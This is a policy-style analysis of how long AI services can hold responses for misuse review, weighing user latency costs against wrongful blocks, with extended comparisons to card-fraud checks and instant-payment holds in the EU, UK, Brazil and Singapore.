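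Extra review time seems to stop helping automated checks within seconds. In perhaps 10 or 20 seconds, a company can wait for the model to finish writing, pass doubtful cases to a better model and let that model reason about a complicated policy. OpenAI's recall figures of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity come from a system of this kind. By then the system has processed everything available, and the evidence that processing it again catches more misuse is weak.

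A two-minute hold is therefore hard to justify on present evidence. It is longer than most automated checks need but too short for most human review queues. It might be justified if an automated investigator used the time to verify an account or ask the user for proof of permission, since that would add facts instead of rereading the text. Na's prediction about decisions that require looking things up suggests that this could work, but none of these studies tested it.

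A hold of several hours makes sense mainly as an alternative to refusing. In the example, about 2,000 of the people waiting are harmless. A reviewer could release their responses, whereas an automatic block would leave them with nothing. Whether they would still want the responses by then depends on what they were doing when they asked.

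## What delay costs users

A ten-second wait can ruin a spoken conversation but go unnoticed in an overnight job. The evidence on how users react to delay comes from experiments, a feature that OpenAI withdrew, and the prices companies charge for speed. None of it involves a misuse check, so it is only an indirect guide to how a hold for misuse review would affect users.

### Waits of up to 20 seconds

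Designers of computer systems have long worked with three rough limits for response time. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, a wait of more than about one second interrupts a train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people are as impatient with language models.

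The study randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token of every response, after which the text streamed at the same speed for everyone. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of changing careers. All of them used GPT-4o.

The length of the wait did not significantly change how often people sent prompts, copied text or started a new chat. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creative work and 5.1 for advice.

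The slower groups did rate the responses slightly higher. On a seven-point scale, the 2-second group rated them 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. For usefulness, the 2-second group rated them 6.19 and the 9-second group 6.44, while the 20-second group's rating didn't differ significantly from either. These gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations, and the wait accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation in each rating.

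The effects are also less certain than they look, because participants gave seven ratings and the wait affected only two. A standard correction for testing seven ratings at once would leave the result for thoughtfulness barely statistically significant and the result for usefulness no longer significant.

About 27% of the 2-second group noticed a delay, compared with 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed one, about 45% said it had little or no effect on them, and 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing. That belief probably explains the higher ratings for thoughtfulness, but it's weak evidence that users would welcome a hold. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor and had to guess what it meant, whereas OpenAI tells users about an additional safety check, which is a less favorable explanation. A hold is also unexpected, while each participant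 had roughly the same wait every time.

The participants had little reason to be impatient. They earned $4 for a session that typically took 25 minutes, faced no real deadline, and couldn't switch to a faster product. They sent five or six prompts on average, so even the 20-second group waited only about two minutes in total. The study was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small change in behavior.

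The 20-second delay appeared to cause some problems for users. Twelve people said they had changed how they used the assistant because of the delay, for example by putting more into each prompt. Seven of them were in the 20-second group. Another participant in that group wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

### When users can compare

Each person in that experiment experienced only one speed, but in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), all 54 participants experienced three. They wore virtual-reality headsets and talked aloud to nine characters, including a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

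When participants named their favorite character, 57% chose one that replied in 1.5 seconds and 20% chose one that took 6.5 seconds. For their least favorite, 61% chose one that took 6.5 seconds. The team varied which characters were slow, so the results don't just reflect preferences for particular characters. When the characters gave no sign that they were preparing a reply, participants also found the slowest ones less engaging and less competent than the fastest, and were less willing to talk to them again.

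Part of the difference from Tan and colleagues' results must come from speech, where long silences are awkward. But it probably also matters that people who use a real service can compare today's response with yesterday's, or with a competitor's.

Slow responses seem to have driven some users away from ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that four months later, in late 2025, OpenAI removed the router for people on the free and $5 plans and sent all their requests to GPT-5.2 Instant, its fastest and cheapest model. A source familiar with the decision told the site that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because the reasoning models were often much slower.

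If that is right, people used ChatGPT less even though the router was supposed to give them better answers. The evidence is weak because the source is anonymous and the account doesn't give the size of the fall. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's own explanation was that Instant now did better on safety benchmarks. A company also has an obvious reason to prefer a model that costs less to run. A misuse hold would also affect far fewer requests than the router did.

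### What customers pay for speed

Prices are better evidence than ratings in one respect, because customers spend real money. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list from November 2026, gives prices for the same model at several speeds. The last column of the table shows the cost of a 1,000-token prompt and the 600-token response used in earlier examples.

| GPT-6.2 Astra service | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the example |
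|---|---|---|
| Batch | $4 / $20 | 1.6 cents |
| Background, within 8 hours | $4.80 / $24 | 1.9 cents |
| Background, within 2 hours | $5.60 / $28 | 2.2 cents |
| Standard | $8 / $40 | 3.2 cents |
| Fast mode | $16 / $80 | 6.4 cents |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $24 / $120 | 9.6 cents |

From March 2027, Ultrafast will cost six times the standard rate instead of three. OpenAI also has a half-price "flex" service on some older models, but it is phasing it out.

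Other companies charge similar premiums. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same standard, batch and fast-mode rates for Claude Fable 5.2 as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) announced two Google services, Flex and Priority. According to the news site Parameter, Flex costs 50% less than Google's standard service, Priority costs 75% to 100% more, and the batch service costs 50% less for waits of up to 24 hours.

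The price of fast mode gives a rough value for a second of waiting. OpenAI's *Fast mode* advertises speeds up to 2.5 times the standard, and Anthropic advertises the same for Fable. If the model normally writes 50 tokens a second, fast mode could cut the time to write the example response from 12 seconds to 4.8. The customer pays an extra 3.2 cents to save 7.2 seconds, or $16 per hour saved. Customers who choose fast mode presumably value their time at that much or more. A three-second hold would cancel about 40% of the time they had paid to save.

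The discounts for waiting show that the inconvenience to users doesn't rise steadily with the length of the delay. On the example response, a customer saves about one cent by accepting a two-hour window, and only another third of a cent by accepting eight hours. A few more hours apparently make little difference once nobody is waiting at the screen.

These figures also reflect what each service costs the company to provide, and they can change quickly. An earlier rate card, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, priced fast mode for one model at 12 times the batch rate, compared with four times for Fable 5.2. That difference probably doesn't reflect an equally large change in users' willingness to wait.

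Users whose responses are held for a misuse check haven't agreed to wait, unlike customers who choose a slower service at a discount. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Background mode shouldn't delay responses, unless using flex*, a developer complained that background jobs that normally took three to five minutes had sat in a queue for about 18 minutes before starting. The developer accepted queues for people who pay less, but was paying full price. One complaint is weak evidence, but users could plausibly react the same way to an unexplained hold.

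### Why the average wait misleads

Suppose a quick first check flags 1% of requests, as assumed earlier, and each flagged request waits ten seconds. The average delay across all requests is only 0.1 seconds, but users whose requests are flagged wait the full ten seconds while the rest have no added wait.

An agent makes so many calls to the model that at least one will probably be held. If each of 200 calls has an independent 1% chance of being held, the chance of at least one hold is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The average would be two holds. At 10 seconds each, the agent would lose 20 seconds, which hardly matters in a job that takes an hour. If a person took four hours to review each held call, the average loss would be eight hours.

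Agents can tolerate short holds better than people in a chat, but long holds could make agents useless for many jobs. To keep the chance of any hold in 200 calls below 5%, a company could flag no more than about one call in 3,900, roughly half the rate at which Anthropic's finished system flagged real traffic.

Long holds can also cost the customer money. An agent sends much of the same material with every call, so Anthropic offers to store a processed copy in a cache. The cheaper kind of cache lasts five minutes. If a hold outlasts it, the customer may have to pay to store the material again before the agent can continue. For Fable 5.2, storing 200,000 tokens again costs $2, while reading them from the cache costs 4 cents. A one-hour cache costs more at the start and would help with a ten-minute hold, but not with a four-hour one.

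The 87% figure assumes that flags are independent, but they aren't, because the calls in one job usually concern the same subject and come from the same account. If a check reads the whole conversation, a suspicious file that an agent opens on its tenth call may still be in the text being checked on its two-hundredth.

At the extreme, 1% of agents might have every call flagged and the rest none. The average delay per request would still be 0.1 seconds, but in a job of 200 calls each flagged agent would lose 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. More realistically, 5% of users might work on sensitive subjects and have 20% of their calls flagged, while nobody else has any flagged. The overall flag rate would again be 1%, but each of those 5% would average 40 holds in a 200-call job and lose almost seven minutes.

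Security and biology professionals are the most likely to be in that group, because their ordinary work contains the words and code that misuse checks are designed to detect. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had strengthened protections for sensitive cyber requests, higher-risk activity and repeated misuse. A security tester who keeps trying variations of an attack on a client's network could appear to fit all three categories.

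Some of these people also have the most urgent work. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) recommends its fastest service for finding the cause of a system failure during an outage, and for identifying suspicious financial activity as conditions change. A team responding to a break-in also needs fast responses. It may have to paste the attacker's code into its prompts, which makes a hold more likely when a delay would do the most damage.

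Companies can spare regular customers these delays through trusted access, which gives verified users fewer restrictions on sensitive work. OpenAI's price list includes separate trusted-access models for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The cybersecurity model costs twice as much as the standard GPT-6 Astra, while the life-science model costs the same. OpenAI requires approval for its cybersecurity program, so a professional may have one long wait at the start instead of many short ones.

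### Live voice

Maslych and colleagues summarize research showing that people in spoken conversation usually answer each other within a second. Gaps of more than two seconds begin to feel unnatural, and after four seconds the conversation seems to have broken down. A reader might ignore a ten-second hold, but many callers would ask whether anyone was there.

Their experiment tested two ways of filling the gap. When the character made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see", replies seemed quicker after waits of 4 and 6.5 seconds, but participants' other opinions of the character didn't significantly improve. A rotating icon with a processing sound had no significant benefit on any rating. Showing a spinner during a hold, as OpenAI advises, may therefore prevent confusion without making the wait feel shorter, at least in conversation.

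Some voice systems write a response as text and then turn it into speech. A model writing 50 tokens a second finishes a 450-word response in about 12 seconds, but saying it at 150 words a minute takes three minutes. The system can check the rest of the response while the user listens to the opening, so the user only has to wait for the first sentence to be checked.

Newer voice models leave less room for delay. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that listen and respond continuously, without waiting for the user's turn to end. A user can interrupt at any moment and change what the model should say next.

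OpenAI checks what the user and the model say during a voice call. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. Interrupting a response avoids a silence before the model speaks, but the user may already have heard some of the harmful content.

GPT-Live can also pass complex work to OpenAI's other models, which apply their own safeguards. A slower check would be easier to add to this work, because someone who asks for research expects to wait for it, and the voice model could keep the conversation going in the meantime.

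### A wait compared with a wrongful block

The earlier case for holds was based on the assumption that a pause of a few seconds is a hundredth as bad as a refusal. If the pause is three seconds, a refusal is as bad as losing five minutes. That seems a reasonable middle estimate, since a user who rewords the question and succeeds on the second attempt might lose 45 seconds, while a professional who has to abandon the task could lose an afternoon.

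A service can use the same five minutes to estimate how much time its users lose in total. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, the quick check flagged about 100,000 harmless requests, and the slower check cleared all but about 2,000 of them. If each of the 100,000 waits three seconds, users lose about 83 hours a day. They lose another 167 hours to the 2,000 wrongly blocked requests, at five minutes each, assuming no person reviews those cases.

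The holds add up to 250 hours a day. If the company had instead blocked everything the quick check flagged, harmless users would have lost more than 8,300 hours. A short hold is therefore better for users than an immediate block.

Compared with answering everyone immediately, the two checks add those 250 hours of waiting. They stop about 85 harmful requests a day, so harmless users wait nearly three hours in total for each one stopped. At fast mode's $16 an hour, that time is worth about $47. Most people would accept that delay to stop a serious attack, but perhaps not to stop a request whose answer is easy to find elsewhere. If 10 of the 10 million requests were harmful instead of 100, the total wait for each one stopped would be about ten times as long.

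Wrongful blocks, the equivalent of false declines in payments, account for two-thirds of the lost time. Halving the slower check's false positive rate would save users as much time as removing the wait. A company that wants to reduce the burden on users should therefore be wary of speeding up the slower check if that makes it less accurate.

A weaker model can sometimes answer flagged requests immediately, as Opus does for Fable. If that answer is good enough, a false positive may delay the user by only a second or two, so a three-second hold would be worse. Users whose task needs the stronger model may still prefer to wait.

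A four-hour hold is much worse than a refusal that wastes five minutes, if the user spends the four hours waiting. Users who see only a spinner may do that, because they don't know the review will take hours. If they learn this immediately, they can reword the request, try another model or work on something else. They are then no worse off than after a refusal, and they may still get the response they wanted.

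## Card payments: a decision in milliseconds and reversal afterwards

Banks decide on card payments almost instantly and correct many of their mistakes later. In 2024, people made about 111 billion payments, or roughly 3,500 a second, with cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) counts about 17 million of these payments as fraudulent, which is one in 6,500, a base rate of 0.015%.

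At that volume, people can review only a tiny share of payments, and few customers would wait at a till for a review. The bank therefore relies on an automated check, which sometimes approves a fraudulent payment or declines a legitimate one.

### From the till to the chargeback

A card purchase involves a cardholder, the cardholder's bank (the issuer), a merchant and the merchant's bank (the acquirer). A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks.

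When the customer taps a card or types in its number, the merchant's system sends a request through the acquirer and the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid and the account has enough money or credit. A fraud model also compares the payment with the card's history and scores its risk. A €40 grocery bill near the cardholder's home would normally score low, while a fourth electronics order in ten minutes, from a new device, would score high. The issuer then approves the payment, declines it or asks for more proof of identity, a decision called authorization.

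Authorization reserves the money without moving it. In clearing, the merchant submits the final amount and the issuer posts it to the cardholder's account. In settlement, the banks pay each other and the merchant gets its money. If the cardholder later disputes the payment, the issuer can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the acquirer and usually, in turn, from the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence such as proof of delivery.

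| Step | Who acts | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud scoring | Issuer or network | A fraction of a second |
| Authorization | Issuer | Seconds at most, while the customer waits |
| Clearing | Merchant and acquirer | Hours to days |
| Settlement | Both banks | Days |
| Dispute and chargeback | Cardholder, then both banks | Weeks to months |

Only the first two steps keep the customer waiting.

### Who pays for a quick mistake

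Wrongly approving a payment is tolerable mainly because the loss is small and somebody can repay it. The average fraudulent card payment in the European data was about €76. The issuer can refund that amount in full and cancel the card, which leaves the cardholder roughly where they started.

A chargeback rarely recovers money from the thief. In 2024, reported losses from card fraud were €1.329 billion, about equal to the total value of the fraud, so the reversals seem to have mostly determined who bore the loss.

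Customers bore 38% of those losses, a high share for a system known for refunds. Payment companies and others, such as the bank on the other side of the payment, bore the rest. The split varied widely by country. In Ireland, payment companies covered over 80% of card losses, while customers often bore more than 70% in countries such as Slovakia and Hungary. The EBA and ECB suggest that inconsistent reporting and national differences in the meaning of "authorisation" and "gross negligence" may partly explain the variation.

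Customers bore about 85% of the losses from bank transfers, a much larger share than with cards. Banks have begun to hold some suspicious transfers instead of relying on recovering the money afterwards.

Liability also affects how carefully companies decide. Under European rules, a payment company that chooses to skip an extra identity check is liable if the payment was unauthorized. It therefore has to weigh the benefit of a faster checkout against the fraud it lets through.

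### Disputes as training data

The issuer also uses disputes to train the next version of the fraud model, labelling disputed payments as fraudulent and assuming that undisputed ones were legitimate. AI companies rarely get feedback this clear, because someone who receives help with an attack has no reason to report it.

The labels arrive late, however. In 2024, 0.068% of online card payments were fraudulent, or about 680 in every million. Suppose cardholders report half of those 680 within 30 days. A bank that retrains its model at that point will train it with the other 340 mislabelled as legitimate. If the bank waits several months, it will have more of the correct labels, but criminals may have moved on to other methods.

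Official statistics have the same problem, because payment companies report a loss when they record it in their books, which may be in a later period than the fraud itself. Card losses rose 29% in 2024 while the value of card fraud rose only 4%, and this delay could account for some of the difference. The EBA and ECB also revise their figures regularly and warn against comparing one year's report with another's.

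Many fraudulent payments are never labelled as fraud, since a cardholder may not notice a small charge. Cardholders may also dispute genuine purchases ("friendly fraud"), which produces false labels. Adams (2026) reports in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* that Adyen, a Dutch payment processor, warns that an overall fall in payments crime hides a shift towards consumer abuse that is hard to spot. Adyen handles payments for merchants, who lose money to such disputes, so this is a vendor's view rather than a neutral estimate.

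A generous refund policy can reduce what a bank learns about fraud. With direct debits, which let a company collect money from a customer's account, the customer can generally get a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, and payment companies don't have to find out whether fraud was the cause. Thirteen countries reported no direct debit fraud in 2024, which probably reflects how cases were labelled more than how much fraud occurred.

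Some fraud labels are too vague to be very useful for training a model. Companies put 38% of in-store card fraud by value into a category for "other" payments made by fraudsters. The EBA and ECB wonder whether companies use this category when they are unsure what happened.

Payments that the issuer declines leave another gap in its data. No money moves, so nobody disputes the payment, and the issuer may never learn whether the customer was honest. A model trained only on approved payments can repeat the same mistake for years. An issuer could fix this by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline and waiting to see which ones cardholders dispute. The issuer can afford this experiment at €76 per fraud.

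### Extra checks for riskier payments

A bank that doubts a payment can ask the customer for more evidence instead of declining it. European law requires this by default for electronic payments, with exemptions. The rule, called strong customer authentication, requires at least two kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the resulting code works only for that amount and that merchant, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to buy something else.

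The rules focus on online payments because most card fraud occurs there. Remote payments, mainly online purchases, made up about 28% of the value of card payments in 2024 but about 83% of the fraud. Their fraud rate was 0.091% by value, 13 times the rate for in-person payments.

Several kinds of payment can skip the extra step, including small contactless payments, repeated payments to the same merchant and payments to merchants the customer has listed as trusted. The most useful exemption for deciding which AI requests to delay is transaction risk analysis. It lets a payment company skip the step if a real-time check finds nothing suspicious, such as unusual spending or an abnormal location, and if the company's recent fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these limits for online card payments:

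| Company's fraud rate, by value | Largest payment that can skip the extra step |
|---|---|
| 0.13% or less | €100 |
| 0.06% or less | €250 |
| 0.01% or less | €500 |

A company that handles €100 million of online card payments in a quarter can therefore have up to €130,000 of fraud and still exempt payments of up to €100. To exempt payments of up to €500, it has to keep fraud to €10,000 or less.

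If the largest exempt payment is as risky as the company's average payment, the expected fraud on it is the fraud rate multiplied by the payment limit, which comes to 13 cents, 15 cents and 5 cents for the three limits. A company must show a lower fraud rate to exempt larger payments, so the expected loss on each one stays small.

The fraud rate is hard to manipulate. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the relevant chapter of the rules, requires companies to count fraud even when they later recover the money. They must also count authenticated and exempt payments together, so they can't lower the rate by leaving out exempt payments. But the rate covers a rolling quarter, so it may miss recent fraud that cardholders haven't yet reported.

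An online payment usually involves two payment companies, the issuer and the acquirer. The EBA confirms in a published answer that only the company applying the exemption has to be below the limit. An acquirer below the limit can therefore offer its merchants a smoother checkout even if the issuer is above it.

A company with Europe's average online card fraud rate of 0.091% would qualify for the €100 limit but not the €250 one. The comparison is rough because the average includes some payments that a company would leave out of its own calculation.

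The limits may change, because a new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. According to Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, the compromise text keeps the core requirement, clarifies the exemptions and calls for the EBA to update the technical standards. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament gave its approval on December 1, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives December 14 as the date of the final vote. Companies have to work with the 2017 figures until the EBA rewrites the standards.

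### Whether the extra step reduces fraud

In 2024, card payments within the EEA without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it, both by value and by number. When the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA, the rate without authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

Authenticated and unauthenticated payments are very different, and nobody chose at random which payments would get the extra step, so the gap in their fraud rates doesn't show that the step cuts fraud by half or more. Customers authenticated 40% of electronic card payments, but these made up 64% of the value, so the average authenticated payment was about 2.7 times as large as the average unauthenticated one. Most of the unauthenticated payments made in person were contactless, with a fraud rate that rounds to zero.

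The selection could bias the comparison in either direction. Companies use risk analysis to pick out safe payments, which makes the unauthenticated group look safer than a random selection would. But the group also includes telephone orders and payments that merchants start themselves, which may be riskier for other reasons.

Such a comparison can mislead. Among bank transfers, those with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it. The EBA and ECB explain that companies apply strong authentication to larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts. That explanation is sensible, and it is a reason to be equally cautious about the favourable result for cards.

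In announcing the report, the EBA (2025) also said that card fraud was 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA than for domestic payments. European law doesn't require the extra step outside the EEA, but some of the gap may come from crossing a border at all. A lack of authentication can't explain the whole gap, because even authenticated payments had much higher fraud rates when they went outside the EEA.

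A better test would ask a random half of customers whose payments qualify for an exemption to complete the extra authentication step, then compare fraud and completed sales between the two groups. Even without such a test, it seems likely that authentication prevents a good deal of card fraud. The largest category of online card fraud is the use of stolen card details, and a thief who has only the card number can't approve a payment on the owner's phone. Authentication prevents much less fraud when a criminal persuades the owner to approve the payment.

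Fraud rates also vary widely among online payments that skip the step. These are the rates for the second half of 2024:

| Reason for skipping the extra step online | Fraud rate, by value |
|---|---|
| Trusted merchant | 0.02% |
| Secure corporate system | 0.02% |
| Risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Payment started by the merchant | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |
| Other | 0.16% |

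Payments that companies had judged low-risk were only slightly safer than the average online card payment. The average includes payments that passed the extra check, so the small difference doesn't necessarily mean the risk analysis failed. Payments to merchants the customer had already approved were much safer, which suggests that an established relationship can be a better sign of safety than a quick risk score.

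Low-value payments had a worse fraud record than one might expect. A small payment limits the loss from one fraud, but it doesn't make fraud less likely, and criminals can test stolen card numbers in bulk with small purchases. The EBA and ECB also think fraudsters may be targeting payments covered by common exemptions. When the rules for skipping a check are published, attackers can imitate whatever is exempt.

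### Reviewing an order before it ships

A merchant that sells physical goods has another chance to stop fraud after the issuer approves the payment. If a customer orders a camera at 8 p.m. and the courier collects parcels at 10 the next morning, the merchant has 14 hours to review the order. The customer already expects to wait for the parcel, so the review adds no delay unless it makes the parcel miss the collection.

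A reviewer can use that time to find new facts by comparing the delivery address with earlier orders, checking whether the phone number works, or calling the customer. This makes the review more promising than a long hold in which the reviewer only rereads the same text.

The review has to pay for itself. Suppose a merchant receives 1,000 orders and flags 20 for five-minute reviews, which cost €2.50 each, or €50 in total. If two of the 20 orders are fraudulent, the reviewer catches both, and the goods cost the merchant 80% of the sale price, the reviews break even when the average flagged order is worth about €31. A camera shop should probably review its flagged orders, but a shop selling €10 phone cases should rely on automated screening.

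A merchant that delivers immediately can't review an order without making the customer wait. Someone who buys a video game code expects it within seconds, and a thief can use or resell it before anyone looks at the order. The merchant must either delay delivery or risk fraud, just as an AI company must either delay a response or risk misuse. A merchant that ships parcels has time to review orders before they leave, so its position is closer to that of a company running an overnight batch job.

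### Honest customers who don't get to pay

A false decline is a legitimate payment that an issuer or merchant rejects. False declines are much harder to count than frauds, because the customer may use another card or leave. The EBA and ECB's report gives detailed figures for fraud and losses but no comparable figure for false declines.

Because fraud is rare, some false declines are unavoidable. At the European fraud rate, 68 of every 100,000 online card payments are fraudulent. A model that catches 80% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag about 54 fraudulent payments and 999 honest ones. Declining every flagged payment would block more than 18 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

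Whether that is worthwhile depends on who loses what. Suppose a merchant makes €20 of profit on a €100 order and would lose €80 of goods to a thief. It should accept the order unless the chance of fraud is above 20%. If the issuer earns only 30 cents on the same payment and would have to cover the whole €100, it should decline once the chance passes about 0.3%. (This leaves out the risk that an annoyed customer will switch to another bank's card, which would make the issuer more lenient.)

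The merchant therefore wants a payment with a 5% chance of fraud to go through, and the issuer doesn't. A decline can be reasonable for the issuer but bad for the merchant and the customer, who have no say in it. If the merchant is liable for fraud, the issuer has much less reason to decline.

The merchant's 20% threshold is also 200 times the 0.1% threshold in the earlier AI example, where a missed attack was 1,000 times as bad as a needless interruption. The merchant can accept a higher threshold because it knows it can lose no more than the cost of the goods.

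Asking customers to authenticate loses fewer sales than declining their payments, but some give up when they have to find their phone or wait for a code. For ordinary low-risk orders, these lost sales can cost the merchant more than the fraud that authentication prevents. Suppose the extra step halves fraud from 0.1% of sales to 0.05%, saving five cents on an average €100 order. If each abandoned order costs the merchant €20 of profit, the saving disappears once one honest customer in 400 gives up.

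If the issuer declines all 999 honest payments that the model flagged, the merchants lose up to 999 sales, depending on how many customers pay another way. If it instead asks those customers to authenticate and 10% give up, the merchants lose about 100 sales. About 900 honest customers would complete their purchases, and most of the thieves with stolen card numbers would still fail the check.

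## Instant payments: why banks now hold suspicious transfers

An instant payment is a bank transfer that arrives within seconds, at any hour, and that the sender normally can't recall. Faster Payments in the UK, Pix in Brazil and UPI in India all work this way. A card issuer can approve a purchase in a fraction of a second partly because the money moves days later and a chargeback can bring it back. Instant payments have neither safeguard, so if the sender's bank misses a fraud, the thief may have moved the money on while the sender is still on the phone.

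Several countries have responded by slowing some of these payments down again. Their rules differ in what triggers a hold, how long it lasts and who has to act before it ends.

### When the victim sends the money

Most checks on a transfer test whether the person using the account owns it. In authorized push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the owner into sending the money themselves. A caller might pose as the bank's fraud team, warn that thieves have got into the account, and tell the customer to move their savings to a "safe" one. The customer types the right password and approves the payment on their own phone, so the authentication that stops a thief with a stolen card number doesn't stop this fraud.

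The "safe" account often belongs to a mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. By the time the customer calls the real bank, the money may have moved through several other accounts.

In some countries, most scams now involve victims making the transfer themselves. This happened in 80.8% of scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) calls account takeovers "negligible" and attributes most fraud to payments that victims authorize. Reported digital payment fraud in India rose about 42-fold between 2021 and 2025, from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion, though it barely grew in 2025.

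The Payments Association (2026), a trade body, cites official figures for Europe of €2.5 billion in fraudulent bank transfers and €2.2 billion in losses. Those losses are about 1.7 times the losses on cards, although the total also includes transfers that victims didn't authorize.

Banks recover little of the money that victims send to scammers. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator, found that sending banks recovered 16% of the value of claims eligible for reimbursement. In Brazil, the average for 2025 was 9.3% of the disputed value, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that stopping a payment saves much more than trying to recover it. If banks held every UK scam payment and one victim in six cancelled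 as a result, the holds would save about as much money as sending banks recover.

### What triggers a hold, and who decides

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Longest hold | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK delay power | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Payer's bank | End of the fourth business day after the order | The delay, the reason and anything the bank needs from them |
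| Brazil's precautionary block | Suspected fraud | Recipient's bank | 72 hours | The recipient learns of the block |
| Singapore's rule on account draining | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours | Payer's bank, under a fixed rule | 24 hours, unless the bank rejects the payment | Immediate notice, with instructions for canceling |
| Cooling-off period at DBS, a Singapore bank | New payee, higher transfer limit or changed contact details | The bank, under a fixed rule | 12 hours | The bank announced the rule in advance |
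| India's proposal, reportedly dropped | Most transfers of ₹10,000 or more that aren't to merchants | Payer's bank, under a fixed rule | One hour | The chance to cancel, with a warning if the payment looks suspicious |
| EU instant payments | No hold | Payer, after a name check | None; the money must arrive within ten seconds | Whether the recipient's name matches the account |

Holds in the UK and Brazil depend on a bank's suspicion, while those in Singapore and India depend on facts about the payment that the customer could work out in advance.

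#### The UK

UK law already gave banks until the end of the next business day to deliver most payments, even though customers are used to them arriving at once. HM Treasury says the 2024 regulations let banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer. The Financial Conduct Authority says this power took effect on October 30, 2024, and was meant to support reimbursement rules that had started three weeks earlier.

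A bank that receives a payment order on Monday has until the end of Tuesday to find reasonable grounds for suspecting fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If it finds them, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the conditions for a delay. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or another bank, and must end it as soon as it has what it needs. It must also compensate the customer for any interest or charges the delay causes.

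Under these limits, a UK bank can hold a payment only to investigate it, and only until a deadline. It can't hold the payment for four days just to give the customer time to reconsider.

#### Brazil

In Brazil, the payment leaves the sender's account in seconds, but the recipient's bank can then freeze the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates a suspected fraud, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. The recipient's bank may have better evidence than the sender's bank because it can see, for example, that an account opened last week has just received money from a dozen strangers. Each sender's bank sees only its own customer's payment.

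If the money has already gone through, the sender can use Pix's special return mechanism, known as MED. Until this year, MED could freeze and return money only from the first account that received it, so a mule could defeat it by emptying that account quickly. Correio Braziliense's *Pix* (2026) reports that the new version took effect on February 2, 2026. Once a customer disputes a payment, banks can now trace the money from account to account on what Banco Central do Brasil calls a tracking graph, then send requests to block and refund it. Itabira Online adds that banks can block a reported account before they finish reviewing the case, but that customers can't use MED to undo a payment they sent to the wrong person by mistake.

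The 9.3% recovery rate predates these changes, so it isn't a fair measure of the new system. Banco Central do Brasil (2026) also lists improvements to the block on a security agenda that appears to run into 2027.

#### Singapore

Singapore's seven largest retail banks introduced a rule on account draining on October 15, 2025, described in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). If a customer with S$80,000 in an account sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send S$15,000 that afternoon, the second transfer would take the total past half the balance, so the bank holds or rejects it and every later transfer.

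The customer can cancel a held payment. If they do nothing, the bank releases it after 24 hours. Standing instructions, recurring direct debits and bill payments to recognized organizations are exempt. The rule covers only digital banking, so it does not apply to cash withdrawals.

The banks chose the S$50,000 minimum to match existing guidelines. A lower minimum could produce too many false alerts, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). But the S$50,000 minimum may leave poorer customers less protected, since S$10,000 can be somebody's entire savings, though banks run other fraud checks on smaller accounts.

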